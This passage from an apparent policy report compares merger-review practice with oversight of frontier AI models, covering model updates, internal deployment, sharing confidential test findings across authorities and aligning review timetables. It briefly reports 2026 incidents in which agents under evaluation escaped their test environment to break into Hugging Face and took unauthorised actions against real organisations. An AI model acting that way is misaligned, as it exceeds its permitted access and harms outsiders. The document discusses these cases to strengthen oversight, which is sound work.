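### When an update becomes a new model

A merger closes once, but a developer can change a model every week by training it further, connecting it to new tools or letting it use more computing power on each task. An authority that clears the January version may know little about the version in use by March.

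The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and treat all later development by the same company as part of that model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An update therefore does not count as a new model or require a new notification. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares small companies from heavy paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives examples of institutions that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities through further training with far less compute.

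Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must update their report to the AI Office when a model's capabilities change materially. California and New York require developers to explain how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that under all these rules the company judges what counts as a material change. It could make many small changes, consider each one immaterial, and end up with a much more capable model that nobody has reassessed.

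Microsoft's growing influence over OpenAI posed a similar problem for the CMA. An authority could require the developer to compare each model update with the last version the authority examined, instead of with the previous update, so that small changes would add up. The authority would still have to choose the tests and decide how large a difference should trigger a review. It could also name events that require a new review regardless of the test results, such as giving the model permission to start training runs.

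### Harm before release

Two incidents in July 2026 showed that a model can act against outsiders while it is still being tested. In the first, OpenAI agents under internal evaluation left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models involved was an unreleased research prototype, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

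The second happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which disclosed it in August. During a cyber test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and the models were not commercially available in that configuration.

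A review that started at general release would have come too late for the OpenAI prototype. But both incidents occurred during testing, and a review itself consists of testing. Neither incident would have triggered a review if "internal use" excludes testing, but including it might force a developer to get permission before finding out whether its model is dangerous. A sensible rule would probably let testing begin without approval but set conditions for it, such as live monitoring and limits on internet access. These conditions would have to apply to public examiners as well as developers. AISI had neither in place for this test and is now adding both.

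### The argument for starting with internal use

The case for attaching review to internal use has four premises:

1. Developers put their most capable models to work inside the company before they release them.
2. A model at work inside the company can seriously harm people outside it.
3. A review that starts at release is too late to prevent this harm, and outsiders have few other ways to notice the danger.
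4. An authority can identify internal use clearly enough, and examine it at an acceptable cost.

The history of GPT-4 and Mythos Preview supports the first premise. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on the subject, predicted that the most advanced systems would keep appearing first inside the companies that develop them.

For the second premise, Kwon and Casper describe how internal models differ from public ones. Staff often use versions that comply with any request, and a company may let a model change its code, launch training runs or direct other models. A model with this access could do damage directly, or indirectly by helping to build a more capable successor that people understood less well. The July incidents are evidence for direct harm, though only under test conditions. The indirect route is more speculative, but it would affect every later model.

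The third premise rests on a difference in visibility between released and internal models. When a developer releases a model, users, researchers and rivals soon find its faults. Nobody outside the company sees an internal model unless the company or an employee discloses it. Illumina's purchase of Grail, which no law required the companies to report to European regulators, was still public enough for somebody to complain, but an outsider cannot complain about a model without knowing it exists. Incident reports help, but they arrive after something has gone wrong.

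Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. One objection is that staff may use dozens of versions of a model in a month, and a standstill on each would halt much of the company's research. A narrower rule would be less disruptive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation on frontier AI, including a wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post. The gap suggests that even a developer in favour of the idea finds a long wait burdensome when its rivals don't have to wait. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a less disruptive measure, a risk report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A report would inform an authority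 without delaying the company, but would not by itself stop a dangerous use.

Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. An internal model may be more valuable than anything on sale, and each official who examines it is another person who could leak it. Kwon and Casper accept this concern but point to banking, nuclear power and medicines, where regulators inspect confidential material under legal protection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a precedent in AI, a pilot in early 2026 in which METR assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot shows that outside review of internal use is feasible, but because the companies had agreed to take part, it doesn't show that a reluctant company would reveal everything an authority needs.

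Vagueness is harder to deal with. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. In the EU it is still an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use at all. Pistillo examines arguments on both sides:

- The Act applies to general-purpose models once a developer places them "on the market", which in ordinary language would exclude a model that never leaves the company.
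- However, a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most useful internal models are part of such a system.
- The same recital exempts models for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) reads this exemption narrowly, so that it would not cover research aimed at a product.

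These rules don't clearly cover a model that helps write its successor, and a developer could reasonably argue that it is exempt. The Court of Justice held in Illumina that companies must be able to tell easily whether a merger needs examination. That ruling doesn't govern the AI Act, but a test based on "extensive" internal use would hardly meet the same standard.

A law could instead name specific events, such as the first use of a model by staff outside the teams that train and test it, or the first time it gets permission to change the company's code. Kwon and Casper also suggest a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model. Such a limit would be easier to verify, but might miss a dangerous model that the company ran sparingly. Companies would also have an incentive to stay just outside each rule, as in merger control, so an authority would need the power to call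 in cases the rules don't cover.

The argument is therefore stronger for notification at first internal use than for a standstill at that point. A developer could send a short report when staff begin to rely on a new model, and wait for a decision only before the riskiest steps, such as using the model to build a successor, releasing it or publishing its weights. An authority would then know which models exist without having to approve every experiment.

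Internal use also creates a jurisdiction problem. Grail had no turnover in the EU, and a model that an American developer uses only internally has no customers in Britain or the EU. Pistillo suggests that the AI Act could still apply if the developer's European staff use the system or its output, but a company could avoid this by keeping the work in the United States. Other countries might then have no right to examine the model when early warning is most useful, and would depend on an American body to tell them what it had learned.

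## Sharing confidential information

Whether an American body could tell other countries what it had learned about a model would depend on what kind of information it held and who had supplied it. Competition authorities have worked out rules for this in mergers. The International Competition Network's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange*, a guide for case teams, separates three kinds of information:

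- **Public information** includes published decisions, press releases and what companies tell their investors. Authorities can exchange it freely. The guide recommends sending links instead of documents, so that nobody has to wonder later whether a document was public.
- **Agency non-public information** is what officials know or think about their own case, such as when they expect to decide, how they define the market, and how they believe the merger might harm competition (their "theory of harm"). The law may not forbid them to share it, but they normally keep it to themselves.
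- **Business confidential information** is what companies hand over, including internal documents, emails, sales data, testimony and offers of conditions. Officials generally need the company's consent before they share it.

Without anyone's consent, officials can explain their economic models, give anonymised summaries of what customers and rivals have told them, and discuss what sort of condition might solve the problem, but they cannot reveal that the companies have offered a particular condition. The two authorities also need an agreement, or at least an understanding, that each will keep the other's views confidential. Even then, an authority that sends its analysis abroad could lose the right to withhold it from a freedom-of-information request at home. Many jurisdictions take the view that this right survives if both authorities are reviewing the same case.

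Some authorities rarely go beyond such exchanges. The International Competition Network's *Practical Aspects of International Cooperation in Merger Cases* (2013) records a seminar at which South Africa's authority listed six mergers it had worked on with foreign counterparts since 2009. The authority had used a waiver in only one, Nestlé's deal with Pfizer, and only with Australia.

### What the law forbids

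American, EU and British law all restrict what officials may do with a merging company's information, in somewhat different ways.

The US Code exempts merger filings from freedom-of-information requests and forbids officials to make them public, except where they are relevant to legal or administrative proceedings. Congress can still see them. The provision doesn't mention foreign authorities, but according to the US Department of Justice's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* (2015), a set of answers to companies' questions, the American agencies believe their confidentiality rules generally prevent them from discussing a company's material with foreign authorities.

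Under the EU Merger Regulation, officials may use what they learn only for the request, investigation or hearing in question. Officials at the Commission and in the member states may not disclose anything that professional secrecy covers, according to the text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Professional secrecy*.

British law generally bans disclosing information about a business that an authority obtained through its official functions. Breaking the ban is a criminal offence. The CMA's *Transparency and disclosure* explains that Parliament has created exceptions, known as gateways. Consent is one gateway, but others let the authority send information abroad without it.

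### How a waiver works

A waiver takes the form of a letter. The American agencies published a standard version in 2013 and want companies to use it in almost all civil cases. The procedure has five steps:

1. The company offers a waiver, or an agency asks for one. Both sides gain most if this happens early, while officials are still working out what might be wrong with the deal.
2. A representative of the company signs the letter. The agency does not sign it. The company usually sends separate letters to the foreign authorities at the same time, because the American letter only frees the American agencies to share what they hold.
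3. In the letter, the company names the investigation and every authority that may receive information. It consents to the sharing of documents, data, testimony and proposed conditions that it supplied in that investigation, including where these appear in the agency's own analysis.
4. Officials share the information, mostly in conversation, although they sometimes give one another access to documents.
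5. The receiving authority protects the information under its own law. The American agencies treat material from abroad as if they had requested it from the company themselves.

A company that wants narrower waiver terms has to persuade the agency's management. Customers and rivals that gave evidence can sign their own waivers, but the merging companies cannot consent for them.

The company keeps its confidentiality protection against anyone the waiver letter does not name. Under the US Department of Justice's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality*, the agencies agree to claim every applicable exemption in response to a freedom-of-information request, and to notify the company in writing if the requester sues. After the case closes, they destroy the documents, or return them if the company asks, with a few exceptions.

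Legal privilege, which protects certain communications between a company and its lawyers, needs separate treatment because its scope varies between countries. A company may have to give one authority a document that it could withhold from another. The American agencies promise not to ask foreign authorities for material that is privileged in the United States, and they ask companies to mark such material. If they receive a privileged document, they return it, set it aside or destroy it, and do not use it until the dispute over privilege is resolved.

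Ecolab's merger with Permian Mud Service shows what a waiver can add. Britain's Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, was conducting a first-phase review and the DOJ an in-depth one. The two teams could discuss theories of harm, questions for third parties and timing without a waiver. Once the companies granted one, fairly early, the teams also shared internal documents, working papers and information about the American conditions. This helped the British team because the Americans had many more documents and because the British could confirm that part of the deal would change anyway. But the British officials could not rely on evidence they had not seen. The waiver also did not cover third parties' responses, which the teams could discuss only anonymously.

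### Why companies agree or refuse

A company can refuse a waiver. The US Department of Justice promises that refusal will not prejudice the outcome of its investigation, but says it may affect the timing and make inconsistent decisions more likely. The FTC tells companies that waivers often speed up a review. A company that signs can also talk to several authorities at once, and has a better chance of agreeing on conditions that work in every jurisdiction. In parallel British and EU cases, authorities routinely ask for waivers, and companies have found the request hard to resist, according to Freshfields' *EU UK competition cooperation agreement*.

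Companies also have reasons to hesitate before granting waivers. Lawyers at the 2013 seminar worried that business secrets might reach competitors, that a document shown to one authority might lose its privilege elsewhere, and that reviews might take longer if officials had more material. Damro (2011), in *Regulators, Firms and Information*, describes how waivers reduce the advantage companies have from knowing more about their own business than officials do. Damro concludes that transatlantic cooperation has developed mainly to suit the regulators, who want to avoid contradictory decisions because these invite politicians to intervene.

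Companies may be refusing waivers more often. Guillaume Loriot, the EU's deputy director-general responsible for mergers, told a conference in March 2026 that he could see a trend of companies withholding them (Hirst, 2026, *Withholding waivers in merger review is self-defeating, says EU's Loriot*). He called this "shooting yourself in the foot", since the authorities need to talk to find a condition that makes sense for all of them. This is one official's impression, without figures, and he has a reason to warn companies against refusing waivers because he wants them. Loriot did not promise that sharing would produce agreement, and British and EU officials had similar worries about Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision but at first decided differently.

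Even before this, waivers were far from universal. García Pabón and Hogg report that in the 2021 survey by the OECD and the International Competition Network, 33% of the responding authorities had never obtained a waiver when cooperating on mergers. This figure does not measure how often companies refuse, because some authorities may never have asked or may have had few cases that called for a waiver. Respondents named legal limits as the most important obstacle to cooperation.

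Officials in the Philippines and Singapore had no waiver when they examined Grab's takeover of Uber's business in Southeast Asia. The two authorities had a memorandum of understanding, but confidentiality limited their talks to timelines and possible theories of harm. The Philippine authority later described the lack of discussion about conditions as a key difficulty. The two countries ended up with different ones:

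- Singapore banned exclusivity clauses for drivers, made Grab keep its earlier pricing algorithm and commission rates, and required the sale of Uber's vehicle rental business to a competitor.
- The Philippines accepted commitments on maximum prices, price transparency and how fast Grab responded to complaints.

In principle, the officials could have discussed possible conditions in general terms. But the companies had proposed the Philippine conditions, and officials usually need consent to reveal an offer. A waiver would not have solved all the Philippine authority's problems. The authority had ordered Uber's business to keep running independently during the review, but the country's transport regulator then told Uber to stop operating.

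### Exchange without consent

Some governments have decided that a company should not always be able to prevent authorities from sharing its information. British law allows the CMA to send merger information abroad without consent in several situations:

- It can do so when this would help both its own work and the foreign authority's, for example when both are reviewing the same merger. Better Regulation's *Overseas disclosures for both overseas and domestic purposes* gives the current text, which has applied since January 2025.
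- It can help a foreign authority with a merger that it is not investigating itself. It must then consider whether the matter is serious enough and whether the other country would do the same for Britain.
- It can share information under a cooperation arrangement that a minister has designated for the purpose.

In the first two situations, the CMA must consider how well the other country protects confidential information, and the recipient needs the CMA's permission to pass the information on or use it for another purpose, unless its own national law requires disclosure. In every case, the CMA must try to leave out material that could seriously harm a business. It generally warns the company beforehand but does not have to. A minister can also block these disclosures if he or she thinks an investigation belongs in Britain or in a different country.

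American law is narrower. The International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994 allows the agencies to share evidence without consent if the other country has signed a mutual assistance agreement. In 2015 the United States had one such agreement dedicated to antitrust, with Australia. The US Code also excludes evidence that the agencies receive under the merger notification law, although Damro describes American officials as free to share confidential information on the basis of reciprocity. The merger notification law authorises Second Requests, so the exclusion appears to cover companies' answers to those as well as their original filings. Under the Act, the agencies can share evidence about a merger only if they obtained it another way.

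The EU's 2013 agreement with Switzerland allows their authorities to exchange confidential information without consent when both are investigating the same or related conduct or transactions, which can include mergers. An agreement the Nordic countries signed in 2017 also lets their authorities exchange confidential information.

Britain and the EU signed a competition agreement on 25 February 2026. It was not in force in April, according to the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026). InfoEUROPA's *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia* (2026) records that the EU's Official Journal published the text on 19 October, but publication does not by itself bring an agreement into force. According to Freshfields, the EU's Council had to approve this one with the European Parliament's consent, and Britain had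 to ratify it.

The agreement covers mergers, but commentators disagree about whether authorities need companies' consent to share confidential information. EUbusiness reports that consent "will remain necessary", and the law firm Freshfields agrees. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, thinks authorities can sometimes share without it. A&L Goodbody's *EU UK competition cooperation agreement is signed* quotes a clause under which authorities pursuing related cases are to consider asking companies for written consent if one of the authorities requests it.

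Van Bael & Bellis' *EU UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the disagreement: domestic law primarily governs the exchange. The CMA can use its gateways, while the Commission is still bound by its duty of professional secrecy. If that reading is right, the CMA might be able to send the Commission a merger file without the company's consent, but the Commission could not send one to the CMA without it.

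### What a model review produces

Officials who examine a frontier model also hold several kinds of information. The table sorts these by whose agreement they would probably need before sharing them with another country. The classification is an inference from merger practice, and contracts or secrecy laws could change it in a particular case.

| Material | Closest equivalent in a merger | Who would have to agree |
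|---|---|---|
| The examiner's timetable, methods and general concerns | Agency non-public information | The examiner |
| The developer's documents on training and safety | Business confidential information | The developer |
| Test results | An agency's analysis of confidential data | The examiner and the developer |
| Details of safeguards and ways around them | Business confidential information, in part | The examiner and the developer |
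| Access to the model | None | The developer |
| Hazardous biological or cyber findings | Classified evidence, if a government restricts them | The government concerned, and often the developer |

The examiner writes and runs the test questions, but the answers come from the developer's product. The American model waiver treats an agency's analysis as confidential where it contains or reflects the company's information, and the same approach would give the developer a say in whether test results are shared. The examiner may also want to withhold the details, because if its questions leak, a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not, and a good score would then mean little. A short conclusion about the level of risk is easier to share than a full record of the test, but harder for another examiner to check.

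Details of safeguards are more dangerous to share, because others could use a precise account of how testers got around a safeguard to do the same. But more people may need those details. A method that works against one company's model may also work against its rivals' models, so the rivals should hear about the weakness. Merger officials, by contrast, usually need to keep a company's secrets from its competitors above all.

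Developers can warn each other directly, but Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of competition law may discourage them. Felstead recommends legislation or official guidance to clarify what they may share. Several large developers already have a voluntary information-sharing arrangement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though few details are public. An examiner could also pass on a warning without naming the developer whose model it tested, much as competition officials anonymise what third parties tell them.

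Sharing access to a model is different from sharing information about it. An examiner that tests a model on the developer's servers has no copy to pass on, so the developer has to give each examiner access, as in the joint tests by the British and American institutes. If an examiner held a copy of the weights, sending it abroad would give the recipient the product itself. Merger officials never face this problem because they examine only a company's documents.

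Some hazardous findings affect third parties. For example, testers may discover that a model can exploit a flaw in software that neither they nor the developer wrote. The software's maker needs to know about the flaw and have time to fix it before it becomes widely known. A waiver from the AI developer would not cover the maker's interests, just as the waiver in Ecolab's merger did not cover customers' evidence.

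### Would developers' waivers be enough?

A system based on developers' waivers is attractive partly because developers supply much of the information and control access to the model. Before testing starts, a developer could sign a standard letter naming AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office. It might then face fewer repeated questions and tests. Governments could start using such a letter without waiting for new legislation, at least for material that belonged to the developer. In merger control, waivers helped the authorities coordinate conditions on the merger of Linde and Praxair across the Americas.

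However, a developer cannot release a government from its own secrecy rules. The American cyber tests use a classified benchmark, so a model's score may be secret even if the developer is willing to publish it. Similarly, the 1994 Act on antitrust assistance excludes classified evidence, even when the other country has signed an agreement. Governments would need separate arrangements for sharing such findings, including rules about who may see them and how to store them.

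A government can also interfere with the sharing of unclassified material. In September 2026, a White House request interrupted AISI's early access to models that developers had previously been willing to provide. A signed waiver might have made the interruption more awkward, but it would not have required anyone to keep supplying models.

Governments also have commercial reasons to be careful. Damro cites the legal scholar David Gerber's point that political authorities fear a receiving state will use information to help its own companies. Before the American agencies share antitrust evidence under the 1994 Act, they must consider, among other things, whether the foreign state owns an interest that could benefit. An American official might ask the same about a government that had invested in a domestic AI developer.

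Theft is a harder problem for model reviews than for merger reviews. A leaked merger file mainly harms the company that supplied it, so it is reasonable to let that company decide whether to share it. A leaked method for bypassing a model's biological safeguards could harm people who had no part in the decision. Merger information also often becomes less harmful with age. The CMA usually considers financial data more than two years old unlikely to cause harm, whereas instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could remain useful for much longer. Returning or destroying a document, as the American agencies do with merger papers, does not help if somebody has already copied it or remembers the important part.

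Examiners could reduce this risk by sharing less material. The CMA sometimes uses a disclosure room, where companies' advisers can inspect confidential data under supervision, normally on the CMA's premises. Foreign model examiners could similarly inspect material at the institute that already holds it. They could also send that institute their tests and receive only the results, which would be fairly practical because several institutes already use Inspect, AISI's testing software. The foreign examiners would still have to trust the host to run the tests properly, or watch it run them.

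The most common difficulty may be that developers refuse to sign waivers. Without a standstill that delays release until the review ends, an AI developer has less reason to sign than merging companies do. It may still want to avoid repeating tests, particularly if the results are good. A developer whose model performed badly has more reason to refuse, so examiners who relied only on waivers might share reassuring results more often than worrying ones.

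Without a waiver, examiners could still exchange their own views, if their agreements with developers allowed it. AISI might tell the AI Office that it was worried about a model's cyber capabilities without handing over the test record. That could be enough for the AI Office to investigate using its own powers. A warning from the AI Office would help AISI less, since AISI has no such powers.

The AI Office may also be able to share confidential information without asking the developer. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect such information, but lets the Commission exchange it where necessary with foreign regulators if the Commission has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This is closer to the British gateways for mergers than to a waiver. It would not automatically let AISI or CAISI share information in return, and the Commission would have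 to decide whether a testing institute without regulatory powers counted as a foreign regulator.

Britain could create a comparable gateway for AISI, perhaps limited to serious dangers and subject to the same restrictions on further use as merger files. But some developers might provide less if they knew AISI could send their information abroad against their wishes.

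## Aligning review timetables

Two authorities gain most from sharing information while both are still working on a case. Once one has decided, it can explain its reasoning but will rarely reopen the matter, and the other may not yet know what to ask. The US-EU Merger Working Group therefore wants American and European investigations to run roughly in parallel. It lets companies choose their filing dates and promises not to hold it against them if they prefer a different timetable.

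### Four sets of deadlines

Each country's law sets its own review periods. The totals below are in calendar days for a merger that goes through both phases. They are not adjusted for public holidays, pauses or extensions.

| Jurisdiction | First phase | In-depth phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days | Ends 30 days after both companies have substantially complied with the Second Request | No fixed total |
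| European Union | 25 working days | 90 working days | 161 days |
| United Kingdom | 40 working days | 24 weeks | 224 days |
| China | 30 days | 90 days, plus up to 60 more | 120 to 180 days |

The length of an American review depends on how quickly the companies produce their documents. Applied Antitrust (2026), a law school course text, puts an in-depth review at "multiple months". For a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares, the FTC gives shorter periods of 15 days and then 10. The European Commission gets another 15 working days for its review if the companies offer conditions late in the second phase, and up to 20 more with their agreement. The CMA can extend its review by eight weeks.

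Suppose two companies file in all four places on the same Monday. If nobody finds a problem, the American and Chinese review periods end after 30 days, the EU's after 35 and Britain's after 56. The gap becomes much wider if every authority opens an in-depth review. The Commission's decision would then be due nine weeks before the CMA's, and the American date would depend on the companies.

Companies also find it hard to file everywhere on the same day. In Brussels, London and Beijing, the review period starts only when the authority has a complete notification, and companies often spend months discussing drafts with officials first. García Pabón and Hogg add that some countries require companies to file within a set time after signing the deal, while others let them choose when to file. Each authority asks for different documents, sometimes in its own language and with official certification.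 Authorities could reduce the paperwork by making their forms more alike and accepting documents in English, but the reviews would still end on different dates.

### Ways to move the dates

Officials first need to know who else is reviewing the deal. They often find out from the news, an online search, the notification form or the companies themselves, according to *ICN’s Merger Working Group* (Askin and O’Brien, 2013). Formal notice from another authority is less common. Officials who are cooperating closely may talk every week.

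In a large transatlantic case, the American and EU teams can invite the companies to a joint meeting about timing. The US-EU Merger Working Group recommends holding it soon after the companies announce the deal and, in most cases, before they file anywhere. The companies can then agree with both teams when to file in each place and when to hand over documents. Officials can also coordinate their requests so the companies don't have to search the same files twice to answer slightly different questions.

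The simplest tool is staggered filing, in which the companies file first with the authority that needs the most time. The companies have to guess correctly which authorities will open an in-depth review, because a usually slow authority may find no concerns and finish in a few weeks.

In the United States, companies can sign a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal for a set period after complying with a Second Request. This gives the agency longer than the statutory 30 days and may give the companies a chance to settle instead of going to court. The buyer can also "pull and refile" by withdrawing its filing before the first 30 days run out and filing again within two business days, without paying a second fee. The agency then has another 30 days to resolve its concerns, perhaps without issuing a Second Request.

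Some authorities can suspend the statutory review period, which is known as stopping the clock. The Commission can do this if the companies fail to supply information it has demanded. China's authority has had a similar power since 2022. Before that, companies in difficult cases sometimes withdrew and refiled because the 180-day limit was about to expire. García Pabón and Hogg suggest that authorities agree on pauses with the companies to keep several reviews at a similar stage.

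All of these tools except stopping the clock depend mainly on the companies' cooperation, and companies can delay a deal for only a limited time. A merger contract usually has an end date after which either side may terminate it, and a buyer's financing may expire.

### Working back from one decision date

A hypothetical merger shows how the tools fit together. The companies want decisions from all four authorities on 15 December 2027 and expect an in-depth review everywhere. They assume that China will use its full 180 days and that they will need four months to comply with the American Second Request. Ignoring public holidays, they would have to file complete notifications on these dates:

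- 5 May with the CMA
- 18 June in the United States and China
- 7 July with the European Commission

If the CMA wants three months of discussions before it accepts the notification, the companies have to approach it in early February, ten months before the decision.

This timetable aligns the end of the reviews but not their intermediate stages. The CMA must decide by 30 June whether to open its second phase. By then, the American and Chinese authorities will have had the case for 12 days and the Commission will not have received a formal notification, so the CMA would have to decide with little help from the others.

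Conditions are also hard to time. To keep the Commission to 90 working days in its second phase, the companies must offer conditions before the 55th working day, which falls on 27 October. The CMA would then be 17 weeks into its 24-week investigation and might already have firm views. The American agency might still be waiting for documents, since the companies do not expect to finish complying until 15 November.

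The companies could produce the American documents faster, or spend longer in discussions with the CMA while the Commission caught up. They might also accept decisions a few weeks apart in return for negotiating conditions with everyone at the same time. The last option is probably better, because officials can adjust a draft condition more easily than a decision. In line with this, the US-EU Merger Working Group includes the start of negotiations over conditions in its list of times for consultation.

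### Who gains from the order of filing

García Pabón and Hogg describe two ways companies can use the order of filing to their advantage. Companies may file first where they expect a quick and favourable decision, which they can then show to other authorities, or where they expect the most trouble, to leave time for a long negotiation. Companies often file early in the United States and the EU, whose authorities are well established and often require conditions in cross-border cases.

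Merging companies can also give each authority different information about the deal and about how the other reviews are going. This is harder if officials talk to one another, especially when the companies have waived confidentiality. The OECD and the International Competition Network have suggested that authorities everywhere consider requiring merging companies to say which other authorities they have approached.

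The first authority to review a merger may have to decide before the others have analysed it, so it has less chance to learn from them. But it can negotiate more freely, and its decision becomes a reference for everyone else. The last authority can use what the others have learned, but it faces the same pressure to accept settled conditions as an authority that reviews a merger after closing.

Small authorities sometimes prefer to review a merger last, because a factory sale that a large authority requires may also solve the problem in their own country and leave them little to do. A late filing therefore doesn't prove that the companies are avoiding scrutiny, and may only mean that their lawyers needed more time for the paperwork.

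### Korean Air and Asiana

In 2021 Korean Air and Asiana, the two largest airlines in South Korea, began notifying authorities in 15 jurisdictions of their merger. About half of the authorities carried out an in-depth review, usually because both airlines flew the same routes to their territory.

The Korea Fair Trade Commission cleared the merger in February 2022 on condition that the airlines give up airport slots and traffic rights on certain routes over ten years, and follow rules on their behaviour until they had done so. Australia, China, Japan, the EU, Britain and the United States had not yet decided. The Korean authority had held about 30 calls with authorities in eight jurisdictions, but it could not know what they would require.

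It therefore made its clearance subject to a later hearing, at which it would finalise the conditions in light of the other decisions. Those decisions did change the package:

- China required the transfer of five of the slots on Korea's list and four others.
- Britain accepted a transfer of slots on the London–Seoul route.
- The EU required changes to both passenger and cargo services.
- Japan asked for slots on its own routes and the sale of Asiana's cargo business.

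In August 2024 the US Department of Justice was still negotiating, and the Korean hearing had not taken place. Korean Air completed the purchase in December 2024, almost three years after the first Korean decision.

García Pabón and Hogg present this as a good example of flexibility. It let the Korean authority state its position without fixing conditions that might clash with later ones. But it left the airlines uncertain for a long time, because even their home authority had not given a final answer.

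An examiner of AI models could use the same approach by publishing a provisional finding and setting a date to reconsider it in light of other examiners' results. But the Korean authority could safely leave its conditions open because the airlines could not merge while other reviews were pending, whereas a developer with a favourable provisional finding could release its model the next day.

### How long examiners have had with models

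No American, British or EU law gives outside examiners a minimum period with a model before release. The American order allows up to 30 days for cyber tests before the developer gives the model to trusted partners. Otherwise the developer largely decides how long testers get, and the periods have varied widely. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had months. When testing periods are this short, even a brief interruption matters. AISI's loss of access in September 2026 lasted 17 days, more than half the longest period the American order allows.

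EU bodies waited much longer for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking capabilities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access in September 2026, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations. If both figures are right, the talks began around April, before those partners got the model.

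The American government caused part of the delay by at first barring Anthropic from offering the model to foreign customers, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Some American organisations had also lost access, judging by Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (late June 2026). Anthropic and the EU also had to negotiate how far ENISA could use the model. By the time ENISA could start testing, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access.

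The wait differed between developers. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report. For most of this time, the EU was also negotiating without a legal power to demand access, because the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began only on 2 August.

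ENISA was reviewing late, like a merger authority that receives a filing after the others. It was at a further disadvantage because the developer had already updated the model ENISA was testing, whereas a late merger authority still examines the same deal as the others.

### Four reviewers and one model

In a hypothetical case, four bodies want to examine the same model before release and need 14, 30, 45 and 90 days. The table shows the days each would start and finish under three arrangements.

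| Time needed | One after another | Starting together | Finishing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 to 14 | 0 to 14 | 76 to 90 |
| 30 days | 14 to 44 | 0 to 30 | 60 to 90 |
| 45 days | 44 to 89 | 0 to 45 | 45 to 90 |
| 90 days | 89 to 179 | 0 to 90 | 0 to 90 |

Running the reviews in parallel instead of in sequence cuts the total time from 179 days to 90. This saving matters more for AI models than for most mergers because the technology changes so quickly. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates, mainly from software tasks, that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

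If the trend continued, the time horizons of the best models would double every 3.6 months. They would be about 1.8 times as long after 90 days and about 3.1 times as long after 179 days. By the end of a sequence of reviews, the four bodies might therefore have approved a model far behind the best ones that developers had internally.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put growth over 179 days at roughly 2.8 to 3.5 times. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the trend as well. The calculation also assumes that review does not slow development. If every developer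 had to wait 179 days before each release, public models at least would improve more slowly.

Parallel review also has drawbacks. The developer must answer four sets of questions at once, and its safety staff may be busy with the launch. The examiners may also run similar tests without knowing it. If they reviewed in sequence, each could read the previous body's findings and concentrate on what they left out.

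Whether examiners should start or finish together depends on what they most need from one another. If they start together, the fastest one can warn the rest after two weeks, and the developer can begin fixing a problem early. If they finish together, the faster examiners can use the slower ones' early results and test a version closer to release. But the 90-day examiner would have started on an older version, so its findings might no longer apply.

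Starting the reviews together therefore seems better for models, provided the developer gives every examiner the same version and reports any changes. A major change could still delay the result. If the developer replaced the model's safeguards on day 60 and the slowest examiner had to start again, the whole review would take 150 days. The American pull-and-refile rule suggests an alternative, in which the developer submits the revised model and examiners get a short second period to test only what has changed.

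Timing agreements, also used in merger practice, could partly substitute for a missing standstill. Without any legislation, a developer could sign one with AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office, promising not to release a model until an agreed date. A developer might agree if it wanted all three reviews to start together and finish by a known date, but it could also refuse or insist on a date that suited its launch.

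### A wait of 60 to 90 days

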